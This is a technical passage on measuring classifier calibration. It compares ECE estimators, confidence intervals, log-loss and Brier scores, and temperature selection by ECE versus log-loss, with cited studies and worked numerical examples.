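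V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error. Its versions overestimated the error in 13 to 34% of cases, while most estimators that fit and measure on the same outcomes did so in 69 to 98%. This makes V-ECE better suited to showing that a model is miscalibrated by at least some amount. But the default V-ECE was not significantly more accurate than ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. Methods that reuse the outcomes were better at ranking the eight models on each data set by absolute error, perhaps because an upward bias shared by all eight leaves their order unchanged.

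For squared gaps, V-ECE was more accurate than the debiased estimator. However, the benchmark used equal-width bins for the debiased estimator, which Roelofs and colleagues had found to be worse, and it left out the sweep. The case for V-ECE is strongest when all the class probabilities matter, because sorting whole lists of probabilities into bins is impractical. V-ECE was the most accurate method in that setting, although it typically recovered only 72% of the absolute error. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately for the top prediction.

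### Multiplying neighbouring errors

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, uses neither bins nor fitted functions. It sorts the predictions by confidence, subtracts each confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and divides the sum of the products by n. Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so they should have almost the same true gap between accuracy and confidence, but their outcomes are independent. The average product is therefore close to the average squared gap. For a calibrated classifier whose confidences are all 0.9, the differences are 0.1 or −0.9 and average zero, so the products average zero too. Squaring each difference instead would give an average of 0.09.

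On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, V is at most 2, so the shortfall with 10,000 examples is at most 0.0003.

The trade-off is a noisier estimate. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.9, the standard deviation of rankECE is about 0.09/√n, or 0.0009 with 10,000 examples. A similar calculation for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins gives about 0.00005, which is 18 times smaller. Using pairs of neighbours is rather like using n/2 bins, so there is little averaging to reduce the noise.

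Chatterjee and Barber's experiments do not show this drawback clearly. They compared rankECE with plain binned estimates on artificial data and on four models that classify product reviews, and rankECE came closer to the true error. But they averaged each result over 100 repetitions, which hides most of the noise that a user with one test set would face. They also compared rankECE only with uncorrected binned estimates, although they used a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 examples as the reference value for the product reviews.

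### Confidence intervals

A corrected estimate still varies from sample to sample. The usual way to compute a confidence interval for it is the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the error each time. The bootstrap works poorly near perfect calibration, because it treats chance gaps between confidence and accuracy in the original sample as real.

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024) derives a formula for a confidence interval for the squared version. It starts from a debiased estimate like the one above, but also allows confidences to differ within a bin. With the bins fixed, the estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the classifier is calibrated, but only to 1/√n if it is not. The interval therefore uses the second rate, excludes negative values, and adds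 zero whenever a calibrated classifier could easily have produced the estimate. The theory assumes a fairly smooth accuracy curve and enough predictions in every bin.

In simulations with only 100 examples, the 90% intervals contained the true error about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals missed it far too often when the error was small. Two other general methods were reliable but gave wider intervals.

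The choice of interval changed the conclusion about a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. Its estimated error, the square root of the debiased figure, was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%. On CIFAR-100, one network had an estimated error of 5.2% after temperature scaling and 7.7% after training with a different loss, and the intervals clearly separated the two versions. For a second network, the same two methods gave 5.8% and 6.2%, but the intervals almost coincided, so a choice based on those two estimates would have depended largely on chance.

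### What 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples buy

The table shows, for each amount of data, the error that a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.9 would exceed in only 5% of samples. This gives a rough idea of how much miscalibration can be detected with that much data. The last two columns are square roots of the squared estimates.

| Labelled examples | Accuracy against mean confidence | Debiased, 15 equal-mass bins | rankECE |
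|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.026 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.03 |

With 500 examples, the debiased estimator can show that a raw network is overconfident by ten points, and it doesn't systematically overstate the error as standard ECE does. With so few examples, no estimator can reliably distinguish an error of 0.01 from one of 0.03. The difference between accuracy and mean confidence is the most sensitive check if the model errs in one direction, and the interval of Sun and colleagues shows how much uncertainty remains about the calibration error. V-ECE has to fit its function on 400 examples at a time, fewer than in any of its published tests.

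With 5,000 examples, the debiased estimator and its interval become useful for comparing recalibration methods whose calibration errors differ by more than a percentage point or two. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, the intervals after temperature scaling extended a little under one point to each side, which implies about 1.2 points with 5,000 images. V-ECE is a good addition at this size for anyone who wants a cautious estimate or one that covers every class. No calibration estimate measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

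With 50,000 examples, sampling bias is small enough that standard ECE with 15 bins needs little correction, and the extra data is better used for narrower bins. With 100 equal-mass bins, the plain squared version would still give a perfectly calibrated classifier an error of about 0.013, whereas the debiased version would exceed 0.007 in only 5% of samples. At this size, rankECE also becomes a useful check on the bins. If it is well above the debiased figure, by more than its own noise, calibration gaps of opposite sign are probably cancelling within bins.

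## What ECE leaves out and log-loss includes

A better estimator brings ECE closer to the true calibration error, but the model with the lower calibration error is not always the better model. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that nobody should compare models by calibration error at all. The argument has three premises:

1. A score that selects models should give the true probabilities a better value than any others.
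2. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as log-loss, does this.
3. ECE does not, because forecasts that carry no information about the input can also score zero.

### Two models that ECE and log-loss rank differently

Suppose two classes are equally common. Model A gives each class a probability of 0.5 on every input, like the earlier classifier for pictures of dogs and cats. Model B gives 0.9 to the class it predicts and is right 80% of the time, whichever class that is. With unlimited data, they score:

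| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Log-loss | 0.693 | 0.545 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.34 |

A has the lower ECE, but B has the lower log-loss and Brier score. B's log-loss is 0.8 × 0.105 for its right answers plus 0.2 × 2.303 for its wrong ones.

B is overconfident, but this is easy to fix. A temperature of about 1.58 lowers its confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, which brings its ECE to zero and its log-loss to 0.500. No temperature can improve A, because its two logits are always equal.

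### Why the true probabilities should score best

Ferrer and Ramos defend the first premise by considering how people use probabilities to make decisions. Suppose leaving a sick patient untreated has a cost of 5 and treating a healthy one has a cost of 1. If the probability of illness is p, the expected cost is 5p without treatment and 1 − p with it, so treatment has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/6. A hospital can score a model by the average cost of the decisions made from its probabilities with this rule. The true probabilities give the lowest expected cost, so this score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because predicting 0.9 for a patient whose true risk is 0.3 leads to the same decision and therefore the same expected cost.

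Log-loss adds up such costs over all possible thresholds. In a two-class problem, choosing class 1 when its probability is above a threshold t is the best rule if missing class 1 costs 1/t and missing class 2 costs 1/(1 − t). If an input belongs to class 1 and the model gave that class a probability of q, the decision is wrong for every threshold above q. The total cost is then the integral of 1/t from q to 1, which equals −ln q, the log-loss. If each threshold is given a weight of t(1 − t), the total is (1 − q)²/2, which is proportional to the Brier score. The Brier score therefore gives little weight to decisions with thresholds near 0 or 1.

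A model with a lower log-loss gives a lower average decision cost over this range of thresholds, but not necessarily at each threshold. Suppose the two classes in the earlier example are "sick" and "healthy", and a hospital uses the predictions to decide whom to treat. Leaving a sick patient untreated costs 5, and treating a healthy one costs 1. With model A, the hospital treats everyone, at an average cost of 0.5. With model B, it doesn't treat the half of patients whose predicted risk is 0.1. Their actual risk is 0.2, so the average cost over all patients rises to 0.6, even though B has the lower log-loss. If both mistakes cost 1, the average cost is 0.2 with B and 0.5 with A. B does worse than A only when the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.9, where its overconfidence changes the decision.

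For this reason, Ferrer and Ramos recommend scoring models by the actual costs when these are known and by log-loss otherwise. The first premise is therefore sound for a model with many or unknown uses. It is too strong for a model with a single known use, where the cost of that decision is a better guide than any strictly proper score, but neither case gives a reason to select by ECE.

### What a strictly proper score guarantees

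Write S(p, q) for the expected score of a forecast p when the true class probabilities are q, with lower scores better. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, define a score as proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q, and as strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. For log-loss, the difference between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

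S(p, q) − S(q, q) = Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

This sum is zero when the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise. For the Brier score, the difference is the squared distance, Σ (p_k − q_k)².

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8 and a forecaster's penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome. The expected penalty is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming that rain is certain.

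The second premise is mathematically true, but it describes only the best possible forecast, and in practice the choice is between imperfect models. The formula helps there too. On the same inputs, S(q, q) is the same for every model, so the model with the lower expected log-loss is closer to the true probabilities, as measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. This does not hold across different data sets, because a log-loss of 0.50 may be the best possible on one problem and poor on another. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that lower scores can mislead when the outcomes are distributed differently.

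Two strictly proper scores can also give conflicting results, because they measure distance from the truth differently. Ferrer and Ramos simulated an overconfident model and a perfectly calibrated model on a harder version of the problem. They had the same log-loss, but the overconfident model had the better Brier score. Training with a strictly proper score doesn't ensure good probabilities either. Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that properness is a property of the training objective and guarantees nothing about the trained model.

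### How ECE rewards discarding information

Model A's flaw is easy to detect because its accuracy is only 50%. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a trick that reduces any classifier's ECE to zero without changing its accuracy. The trick replaces the top probability on every input with the classifier's average accuracy and gives the other classes random smaller probabilities. The predicted classes stay the same, but the confidence no longer helps anyone decide which predictions to check.

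Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried a version of this on a vision transformer. They estimated its accuracy from 10,000 ImageNet images, used that figure as the confidence for every prediction, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. On another 40,000 images, with 15 bins, they found:

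| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Average accuracy for every input | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The useless method in the last row is the best of the five by accuracy and ECE, but either proper score shows that it is worse than leaving the network unchanged. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy, ECE and variants of ECE. They don't question those papers' findings, but such results cannot rule out that a method lowered ECE by making confidence less informative.

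The uninformative forecast and the true probabilities both have a calibration error of zero, so ECE ranks them equally. ECE can also rise when forecasts improve. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups, where the frequency of the positive class is 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an ECE of 0 and a log-loss of 0.693. If it predicts 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, every forecast moves halfway to the true frequency. Log-loss falls to 0.632, but ECE rises to 0.10.

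Two perfectly calibrated models both have a true ECE of zero, but in a finite sample, bias in the estimate can give the less informative model a better score. Suppose a two-class model's confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and are perfectly calibrated. With 1,000 examples and ten equal-width bins, its expected ECE is about 0.022 from chance alone. If it instead reported its average accuracy of 0.75 every time, all its predictions would fall into one bin, and its expected ECE would be only about 0.011. Log-loss correctly ranks the varied confidences as better, at 0.50 compared with 0.56 for the constant one.

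The third premise therefore holds, and in practice ECE does worse than the premise requires. Heiss and colleagues, who criticize ECE, still accept that a very high value indicates inaccurate probabilities, so ECE can reveal a fault in a model even though it cannot rank models. In their experiments on ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks, a method that calibrated each network before averaging came second overall on the other measures but was among the worst by ECE.

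### Calibration loss and refinement loss

DeGroot and Fienberg's split of a proper score into two parts explains why log-loss and ECE disagree. For log-loss, it takes three steps:

1. Group the inputs that receive exactly the same list of probabilities p, and let c be the actual class frequencies in a group. The group's average log-loss is −Σ c_k ln p_k.
2. Add and subtract Σ c_k ln c_k. The loss becomes Σ c_k ln(c_k / p_k) − Σ c_k ln c_k.
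3. Average both terms over all groups. The average of the first term is the calibration loss, and the average of the second, with its minus sign, is the refinement loss.

The calibration loss is the divergence between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, and it is zero when they agree. The refinement loss is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the frequencies are known. Every proper score splits in the same way:

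expected score = E[d(c, p)] + E[e(c)]

Here d is the extra loss from predicting p when the frequencies are c, and e is the loss from predicting c. For the Brier score, d is Σ (c_k − p_k)² and e is Σ c_k(1 − c_k).

Model B has two groups, one for each predicted class, and in both the predicted class has a frequency of 0.8 and a stated probability of 0.9:

calibration loss = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

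refinement loss = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.044 |
| Refinement loss | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Log-loss | 0.693 | 0.545 |

ECE, like the calibration loss, doesn't measure refinement, on which B is better than A. Berta and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement loss is the lowest loss achievable by relabelling the model's probabilities. Recalibration can therefore reduce the loss by at most the calibration loss, which is 0.044 for B and zero for A. This is why some researchers select models by refinement loss and recalibrate them afterwards.

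On real data, splitting log-loss into calibration loss and refinement loss is as hard as measuring the true calibration error, for the same reason. When each group contains only one example, the refinement loss appears to be zero and all of the log-loss appears to be calibration loss. Ferrer and Ramos instead fit a recalibration function, using separate data or cross-validation, and measure how much the log-loss falls. This understates the calibration loss if the function is too simple. In one of their simulations, temperature scaling missed most of the calibration loss in a model that assumed the wrong class frequencies.

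They applied the method to networks trained on CIFAR-10. To make log-loss easier to interpret, they divided it by the log-loss of always predicting the overall class frequencies. A value above 1 means the network does worse than this baseline, which ignores the input.

| Network | ECE | Relative log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.101 |
| RepVGG, original | 0.032 | 0.092 |
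| RepVGG, recalibrated | 0.009 | 0.074 |

RepVGG, another image network, gave better probabilities than the ResNet even before recalibration, when its ECE was four times the ResNet's. Someone selecting by ECE would have chosen the ResNet over the original RepVGG and missed the larger gain from recalibrating RepVGG.

ECE can also be low when recalibration would remove most of the log-loss. In a test of whether two recordings came from the same speaker, Ferrer and Ramos found an ECE of only 0.018 for the top probability. The relative log-loss was 1.97, much worse than that of a constant forecast, and recalibration reduced it to 0.008. One of the two classes made up only 2% of the cases. When an outcome is this rare, probabilities can be wrong by a large factor while the absolute gaps, which ECE measures, stay small.

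### A lower log-loss need not mean better calibration

The split also supports the main objection to log-loss as a measure of calibration, which is that a fall in log-loss does not show which of its two parts fell. B, for example, has a lower log-loss than A but is worse calibrated. Some papers, such as *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025), still present lower values of log-loss and the Brier score as better calibration, though this one also reports three other calibration measures.

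The Brier score doesn't solve this problem, because it is a sum of the same kind. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration as a misconception. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the square root of the Brier score is an upper limit on the calibration error over the full list of probabilities, so a score very close to zero rules out a large error. But the limit is usually far too loose to be useful. For model B it is 0.58, while the error measured in the same way is 0.14.

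Log-loss combines calibration loss and refinement loss, so it cannot show on its own how well calibrated a model is. This is no reason to avoid using it to choose a model, since a user benefits from reducing either loss. The objection also doesn't apply when refinement loss cannot change, as when only a temperature is being chosen, though much of the argument against ECE weakens in that case too.

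Making a given model more overconfident raises its expected log-loss on new data. If B's confidence were 0.95 instead of 0.9, its log-loss would rise from 0.545 to 0.640. Log-loss is nevertheless criticized for encouraging overconfidence, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) states that overconfident predictions can produce lower log-loss. This is true of training examples that the network has learned to classify correctly. An overconfident model can also have lower log-loss than a calibrated one if it separates the classes better.

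### One confident mistake can dominate

Suppose a two-class model makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.999 and gets 999 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero, but the single mistake accounts for 87% of its log-loss, which averages 0.0079. If the model had given the true class a probability of one in a million for the input it got wrong, the average log-loss would nearly double to 0.0148, while ECE would hardly change.

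Whether this is a fault depends on the use. If someone acts on the probability, the difference between one in a million and one in a thousand matters a great deal, so Ferrer and Ramos prefer log-loss in high-stakes applications. But one mistake is little evidence of how often such mistakes happen, and a wrong test label would have the same effect. Comparing two very accurate models by log-loss can therefore depend on a handful of examples, which are worth inspecting individually.

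An infinite log-loss is even less informative. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, isotonic regression and histogram binning both had infinite log-loss because they gave some true classes a probability of zero. Log-loss therefore could not show which method was better, or whether each had made one such mistake or hundreds, but the Brier score could still rank them.

This objection doesn't apply to the Brier score, since no single prediction can score more than 2, but the Brier score is not very sensitive to rare outcomes. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a model gives everyone a risk of 0.1%, ten times too low. Its Brier score is less than 1% higher than that of a model that gives everyone the correct 1% (0.01996 against 0.01980), while its log-loss is 25% higher (0.070 against 0.056). Log-loss would therefore be better for a hospital that screens for rare diseases, though someone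 with unreliable labels might prefer the Brier score.

### When only the top class matters

Log-loss depends on the probability of the true class, even when the model predicted another class and the user sees only the prediction and its confidence. In Chidambaram and Ge's result for the constant confidence, about 1.31 of the log-loss of 1.45 comes from the 15% of images that the network misclassified. The true class of each of these images received only one of 999 equal shares of the remaining probability, about 0.00015. Most of the penalty therefore comes from discarding the ranking of the other classes, which someone who uses only the confidence does not need. Switching to the Brier score does not avoid this problem, because it also uses the probabilities of all the classes.

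A better remedy is to treat whether the prediction is right as a two-class problem and score only the confidence. The log-loss is then −ln(confidence) for a right prediction and −ln(1 − confidence) for a wrong one. This is a proper score for the confidence, and unlike ECE, it penalises a model that gives the same confidence every time.

Chidambaram and Ge warn against judging a whole model by its top-class score, because a model that is always wrong can score extremely well. With 1,000 classes, it could give a wrong class a probability of 0.002 and divide the rest equally among the others. The squared error of its confidence would be 0.000004, while its full Brier score would be about 1. Its low confidence is accurate, but its predictions are useless. The top-class score is therefore safe for comparing ways of assigning confidence to the same predictions, but not for comparing models that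 make different ones.

### Whether to report a calibration measure as well

Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting accuracy, a proper score and a calibration error that matches the score. For the Brier score, the matching error is the squared version of ECE, because the average squared gap is the calibration part of the Brier score. They prove that ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, does not match any proper score. Brom's simpler approach is to report log-loss and the Brier score next to ordinary ECE.

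Ferrer and Ramos go further and see no reason to give users a calibration figure. They think it helps developers decide whether to recalibrate, and that only the proper score matters afterward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, however, want a calibration score reported next to every main benchmark result. They looked at reports on recent language models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

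For choosing a model, Ferrer and Ramos are right that a calibration metric adds nothing to a suitable proper score. But their position doesn't account for users who cannot change their model. The hospital with model B has an average cost of 0.6 because it accepts a stated risk of 0.1 as accurate. It cannot detect this problem from a log-loss of 0.545, but an ECE of 0.10 would at least be a reason to look at a reliability diagram. If the diagram showed that the actual risk in this group was 0.2, the hospital would treat these patients too, and its average cost would fall to 0.5.

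## Choosing a temperature by ECE or by log-loss

The case for selecting by ECE is strongest when the only setting to choose is a temperature. Other methods can lower ECE by discarding information, for example by giving every prediction the classifier's average accuracy as its confidence. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted classes and the accuracy unchanged, and it discards no information, because anyone who knows T can recover the original probabilities. The refinement loss is therefore the same at every temperature, and any change in expected log-loss is a change in calibration loss.

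Extreme temperatures don't give a misleadingly low ECE either. As T grows, every confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A network with 100 classes and an accuracy of 78% would then have a confidence near 0.01 on every input and an ECE near 0.77.

Both objectives measure calibration here. When the aim is a low ECE, whether it makes sense to minimise log-loss instead depends on which temperature minimises each objective when none calibrates the network completely, and on how each objective behaves on a limited validation set.

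### Log-loss has one minimum

Log-loss is easier to analyse as a function of β = 1/T. For one input with true class y, it is:

log-loss = ln[exp(βz₁) + … + exp(βz_K)] − βz_y

The slope of this curve is the average logit, weighted by the scaled probabilities, minus the logit of the true class. The slope's rate of change is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the curve is convex, and so is the average over a validation set. Mattei and Loureiro use this to prove that there is exactly one minimum if the validation set contains an error. The curve may not be convex when plotted against T instead of 1/T, but it still has only one minimum.

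Any reasonable search will therefore find the best temperature. Mattei and Loureiro mention one simple option, bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the minimum. At the minimum, the average log-loss equals what we would expect if the scaled probabilities were correct. An overconfident network has a higher log-loss than its own probabilities imply, so it needs a higher temperature.

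If a model makes no errors on the validation set, log-loss favours a temperature of zero. Mattei and Loureiro suggest two remedies. One is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence, but this would leave underconfident networks uncorrected, such as the brain-scan models with a fitted temperature of 0.62. The other is to smooth the objective slightly, which avoids this problem.

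### An example in which the two disagree

ECE and log-loss can favour different temperatures even with unlimited data. In a two-class classifier, the confidence at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)), where the margin m is the logit of the predicted class minus the other logit. For example, half the inputs might have a margin of 1 and an accuracy of 0.70, and the other half a margin of 4 and an accuracy of 0.85. The first group is calibrated at T = 1.18 and the second at T = 2.31, so no single temperature calibrates both.

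If the bins keep the two groups apart, the results are:

| Temperature | Confidence at margin 1 | Confidence at margin 4 | ECE | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no scaling) | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.082 | 0.616 |
| 2.10 (lowest log-loss) | 0.617 | 0.870 | 0.052 | 0.525 |
| 2.31 (lowest ECE) | 0.607 | 0.850 | 0.047 | 0.526 |

In a two-class problem, the slope of the log-loss is the average product of the margin and the gap between confidence and accuracy. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the gaps cancel there when each is weighted by its margin. At T = 2.10, the first group is underconfident by 0.083 and the second is overconfident by 0.021. The second group's gap is about a quarter of the first's, but its margin is four times as large, so the weighted gaps cancel.

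ECE keeps falling beyond this point. Raising T slightly from 2.10 lowers confidence in the second group about twice as fast as in the first, so the second group's gap shrinks faster than the first group's gap grows. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so it falls until the second group is perfectly calibrated, even though the first group already had the larger gap.

Choosing the temperature by ECE instead of log-loss lowers the calibration error by 10%. It raises the log-loss by only 0.2%, but most of the log-loss is refinement loss, which temperature can't change. The rest, the calibration loss, rises by 12%, from 0.0084 to 0.0094. In this example, the two objectives lead to different trade-offs between the two groups.

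The best temperature also depends on the version of ECE. With squared gaps, it is about 1.89, which is lower than the T = 2.10 chosen by log-loss. The squared ECE is 0.061 at T = 2.10 and 0.066 at T = 2.31, the temperature chosen by ordinary ECE, so by this measure log-loss gives better calibration.

### ECE can have several minima

In the same example, ECE has a second, shallower minimum at T = 1.18, where the first group is perfectly calibrated and ECE is 0.059. Between the two minima, ECE rises to about 0.062. A search that started at T = 1 and raised the temperature as long as ECE fell would stop at 1.18 and miss the lower minimum.

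*Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states that equal-mass bins guarantee that ECE has a single minimum. The example contradicts this, because two equal-mass bins would hold one group each and ECE would still have both minima.

Bin edges cause a further problem. Three equal-width bins have an edge at 2/3, and at temperatures below 1.44 both groups have confidences above it. They share a bin, so the first group's underconfidence offsets part of the second's overconfidence. Just below T = 1.44, the measured ECE is 0.029, while the true calibration error is 0.062. Just above it, the first group moves into the bin below and the measured ECE jumps to 0.062. The lowest measured ECE is therefore right next to the jump, at almost the worst temperature between 1.18 and 2.31.

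In practice, people normally use more than three bins, and a validation set contains many different margins. Its predictions cross the bin edges at different temperatures, so the ECE curve has many small jumps instead of one large one. With equal-width bins, higher temperatures also tend to spread confident predictions over more bins, which adds gaps between accuracy and confidence that are due to chance. On a small validation set, tuning by ECE can therefore select a temperature that is too low.

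The standard way to choose a temperature by ECE is a grid search, which computes ECE at many temperatures and picks the one with the lowest value. This takes little compute because the network has to produce its logits only once. Luo and colleagues instead used golden-section search, which needs fewer evaluations but assumes that ECE has a single minimum. They accepted this assumption as an approximation. Their five steps narrow the range from 0.5–3.0 to an interval about 0.23 wide, so the search could add a noticeable error to the temperature.

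### Experiments that favour ECE

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, fitted temperatures both by ECE and by log-loss. For ECE, they tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. They write that tuning by ECE produced "stronger baselines" than tuning by log-loss, but they report only the ECE-tuned results in the main text. For a 50-layer ResNet trained by log-loss on CIFAR-100, a temperature of 2.1 reduced ECE from 0.175 to 0.034.

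Their choice suited their purpose, which was to show that networks trained with focal loss have a lower ECE than networks trained in other ways. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently and correctly. Giving every competing method the temperature with the lowest validation ECE made it harder for focal loss to come out ahead. It doesn't follow that a hospital, for example, should choose its temperature the same way.

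Luo and colleagues tested both objectives with one network each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used the original images and 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, at the highest severity. In each of these 16 conditions, they chose the temperature on some of the images and measured ECE on the rest. They also tried accuracy matching, which sets the temperature so that the average confidence equals the accuracy.

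Averaged over the 16 conditions, their results for test ECE are:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.127 |
| Lowest log-loss | 0.044 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
| Lowest ECE | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy matching | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.020 |

Choosing the temperature by ECE gave a lower test ECE than choosing it by log-loss in 14 of 16 conditions on CIFAR-10 and 15 of 16 on CIFAR-100, but only 7 of 16 on ImageNet. These are not 48 independent tests, because all the conditions for a data set use the same network and corrupted versions of the same photographs. The advantage on CIFAR-100 is still large and consistent enough to take seriously, but it is small compared with the benefit of temperature scaling itself. Tuning by log-loss removed 78% of the original ECE there, and tuning by ECE removed 83%.

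The ImageNet result is surprising because, with unlimited data and an exact search, the temperature chosen by ECE would never have a higher test ECE than the one chosen by log-loss. The nine cases where it did must come from chance differences between the validation and test images or from the coarse search. Most of the differences in test ECE were tiny, so the choice of objective hardly mattered for ImageNet.

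Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, tested focal temperature scaling, which applies a temperature and then a second adjustment, derived from focal loss, with its own parameter. They trained 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and averaged the results over five training runs. Choosing both parameters by validation ECE improved test ECE by an average of about 20% in relative terms, while choosing them by log-loss improved test log-loss by about 1%.

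These percentages don't show that ECE improves far more than log-loss worsens, because most of the log-loss is again refinement loss. The absolute improvements in ECE can also be small. The CIFAR-10 network trained by log-loss with ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.0103. A 20% improvement would be a fall of about 0.0026, from 0.0129, while the standard deviation between training runs was 0.0017.

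Komisarenko and Kull also list the temperatures chosen for ordinary temperature scaling:

| Network trained by log-loss on | T by log-loss | T by ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.35 | 1.40 |

Across three data sets and six training methods, choosing by ECE gave a higher temperature than choosing by log-loss in 14 of 18 cases, a lower one in two and the same one in two. One might expect the opposite, because log-loss penalises confident mistakes so heavily. The example with two margins suggests an explanation. At the temperature with the lowest log-loss, the most confident predictions may still be overconfident while the others are underconfident, and ECE can then fall further as T rises. The differences are modest, though, and the three in the table are about one step in Mukhoti and colleagues' grid.

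### Matching average confidence to accuracy

Accuracy matching chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy, without using bins or log-loss. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so bisection finds this temperature if the accuracy is above 1/K. Mattei and Loureiro describe the same idea as "expectation consistency", the name Clarté and colleagues gave it in 2023. They report that it was competitive with log-loss and outperformed it on some artificial problems.

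In Luo and colleagues' results, accuracy matching gave a lower ECE than tuning by log-loss in 14 of 16 conditions on CIFAR-10, all 16 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet. It also gave a lower ECE than tuning by ECE in 11 conditions on CIFAR-10, 6 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet. This suggests that much of the advantage of tuning by ECE over log-loss in these experiments came from getting the average confidence right rather than from the detail that bins add.

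One possible reason is that log-loss uses the probabilities of all the classes, and the temperature that is best for all of them may not be best for the confidence alone. Someone who uses only the confidence could instead fit T by the two-class log-loss for whether the prediction is right, which would also be fairer to compare with ECE than the full log-loss.

Accuracy matching is equivalent to minimising ECE with a single bin, so it has the largest possible binning bias. In the example with two margins, it gives T = 1.73, which leaves the first group underconfident by 0.06 and the second overconfident by the same amount. The average confidence equals the accuracy, but the true calibration error is 0.060, compared with 0.052 at the temperature chosen by log-loss. Accuracy matching works best when one temperature can bring most predictions close to calibration.

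### Judging a temperature by the measure that chose it

These experiments share the weakness of using ECE to evaluate ECE tuning. Luo and colleagues chose the temperature using 15 bins because they evaluated it with 15 bins. Komisarenko and Kull used 15 equal-mass bins for both purposes.

The temperature and the final ECE came from different images, so the results show that tuning by ECE tends to lower ECE on new data from the same source. It is less clear how much the true calibration error falls. If a temperature lowers validation ECE by making opposite gaps cancel within bins, the same gaps will probably cancel in the same bins of the test set. In the three-bin example, T = 1.44 would give a low ECE on any number of new examples, even though the true error is more than twice as large.

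Tuning by a proper score has the same kind of advantage when log-loss is the test. Komisarenko and Kull found that each objective did better by its own measure, as one would expect, but this does not show which temperature is more useful. A better test would use a measure that neither method had minimised, such as the debiased squared error, V-ECE, or the average loss from the decisions, if those losses are known. At the least, a study that tunes by ECE should also report log-loss and compute the test ECE with different bins.

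A temperature tuned by ECE may still be acceptable if it raises log-loss. In the example, log-loss rose by 0.001 while calibration error fell. A large increase would be a warning that the tuning had settled on a false minimum of ECE or that the probabilities of the less likely classes had become poor.

### How much validation data each method needs

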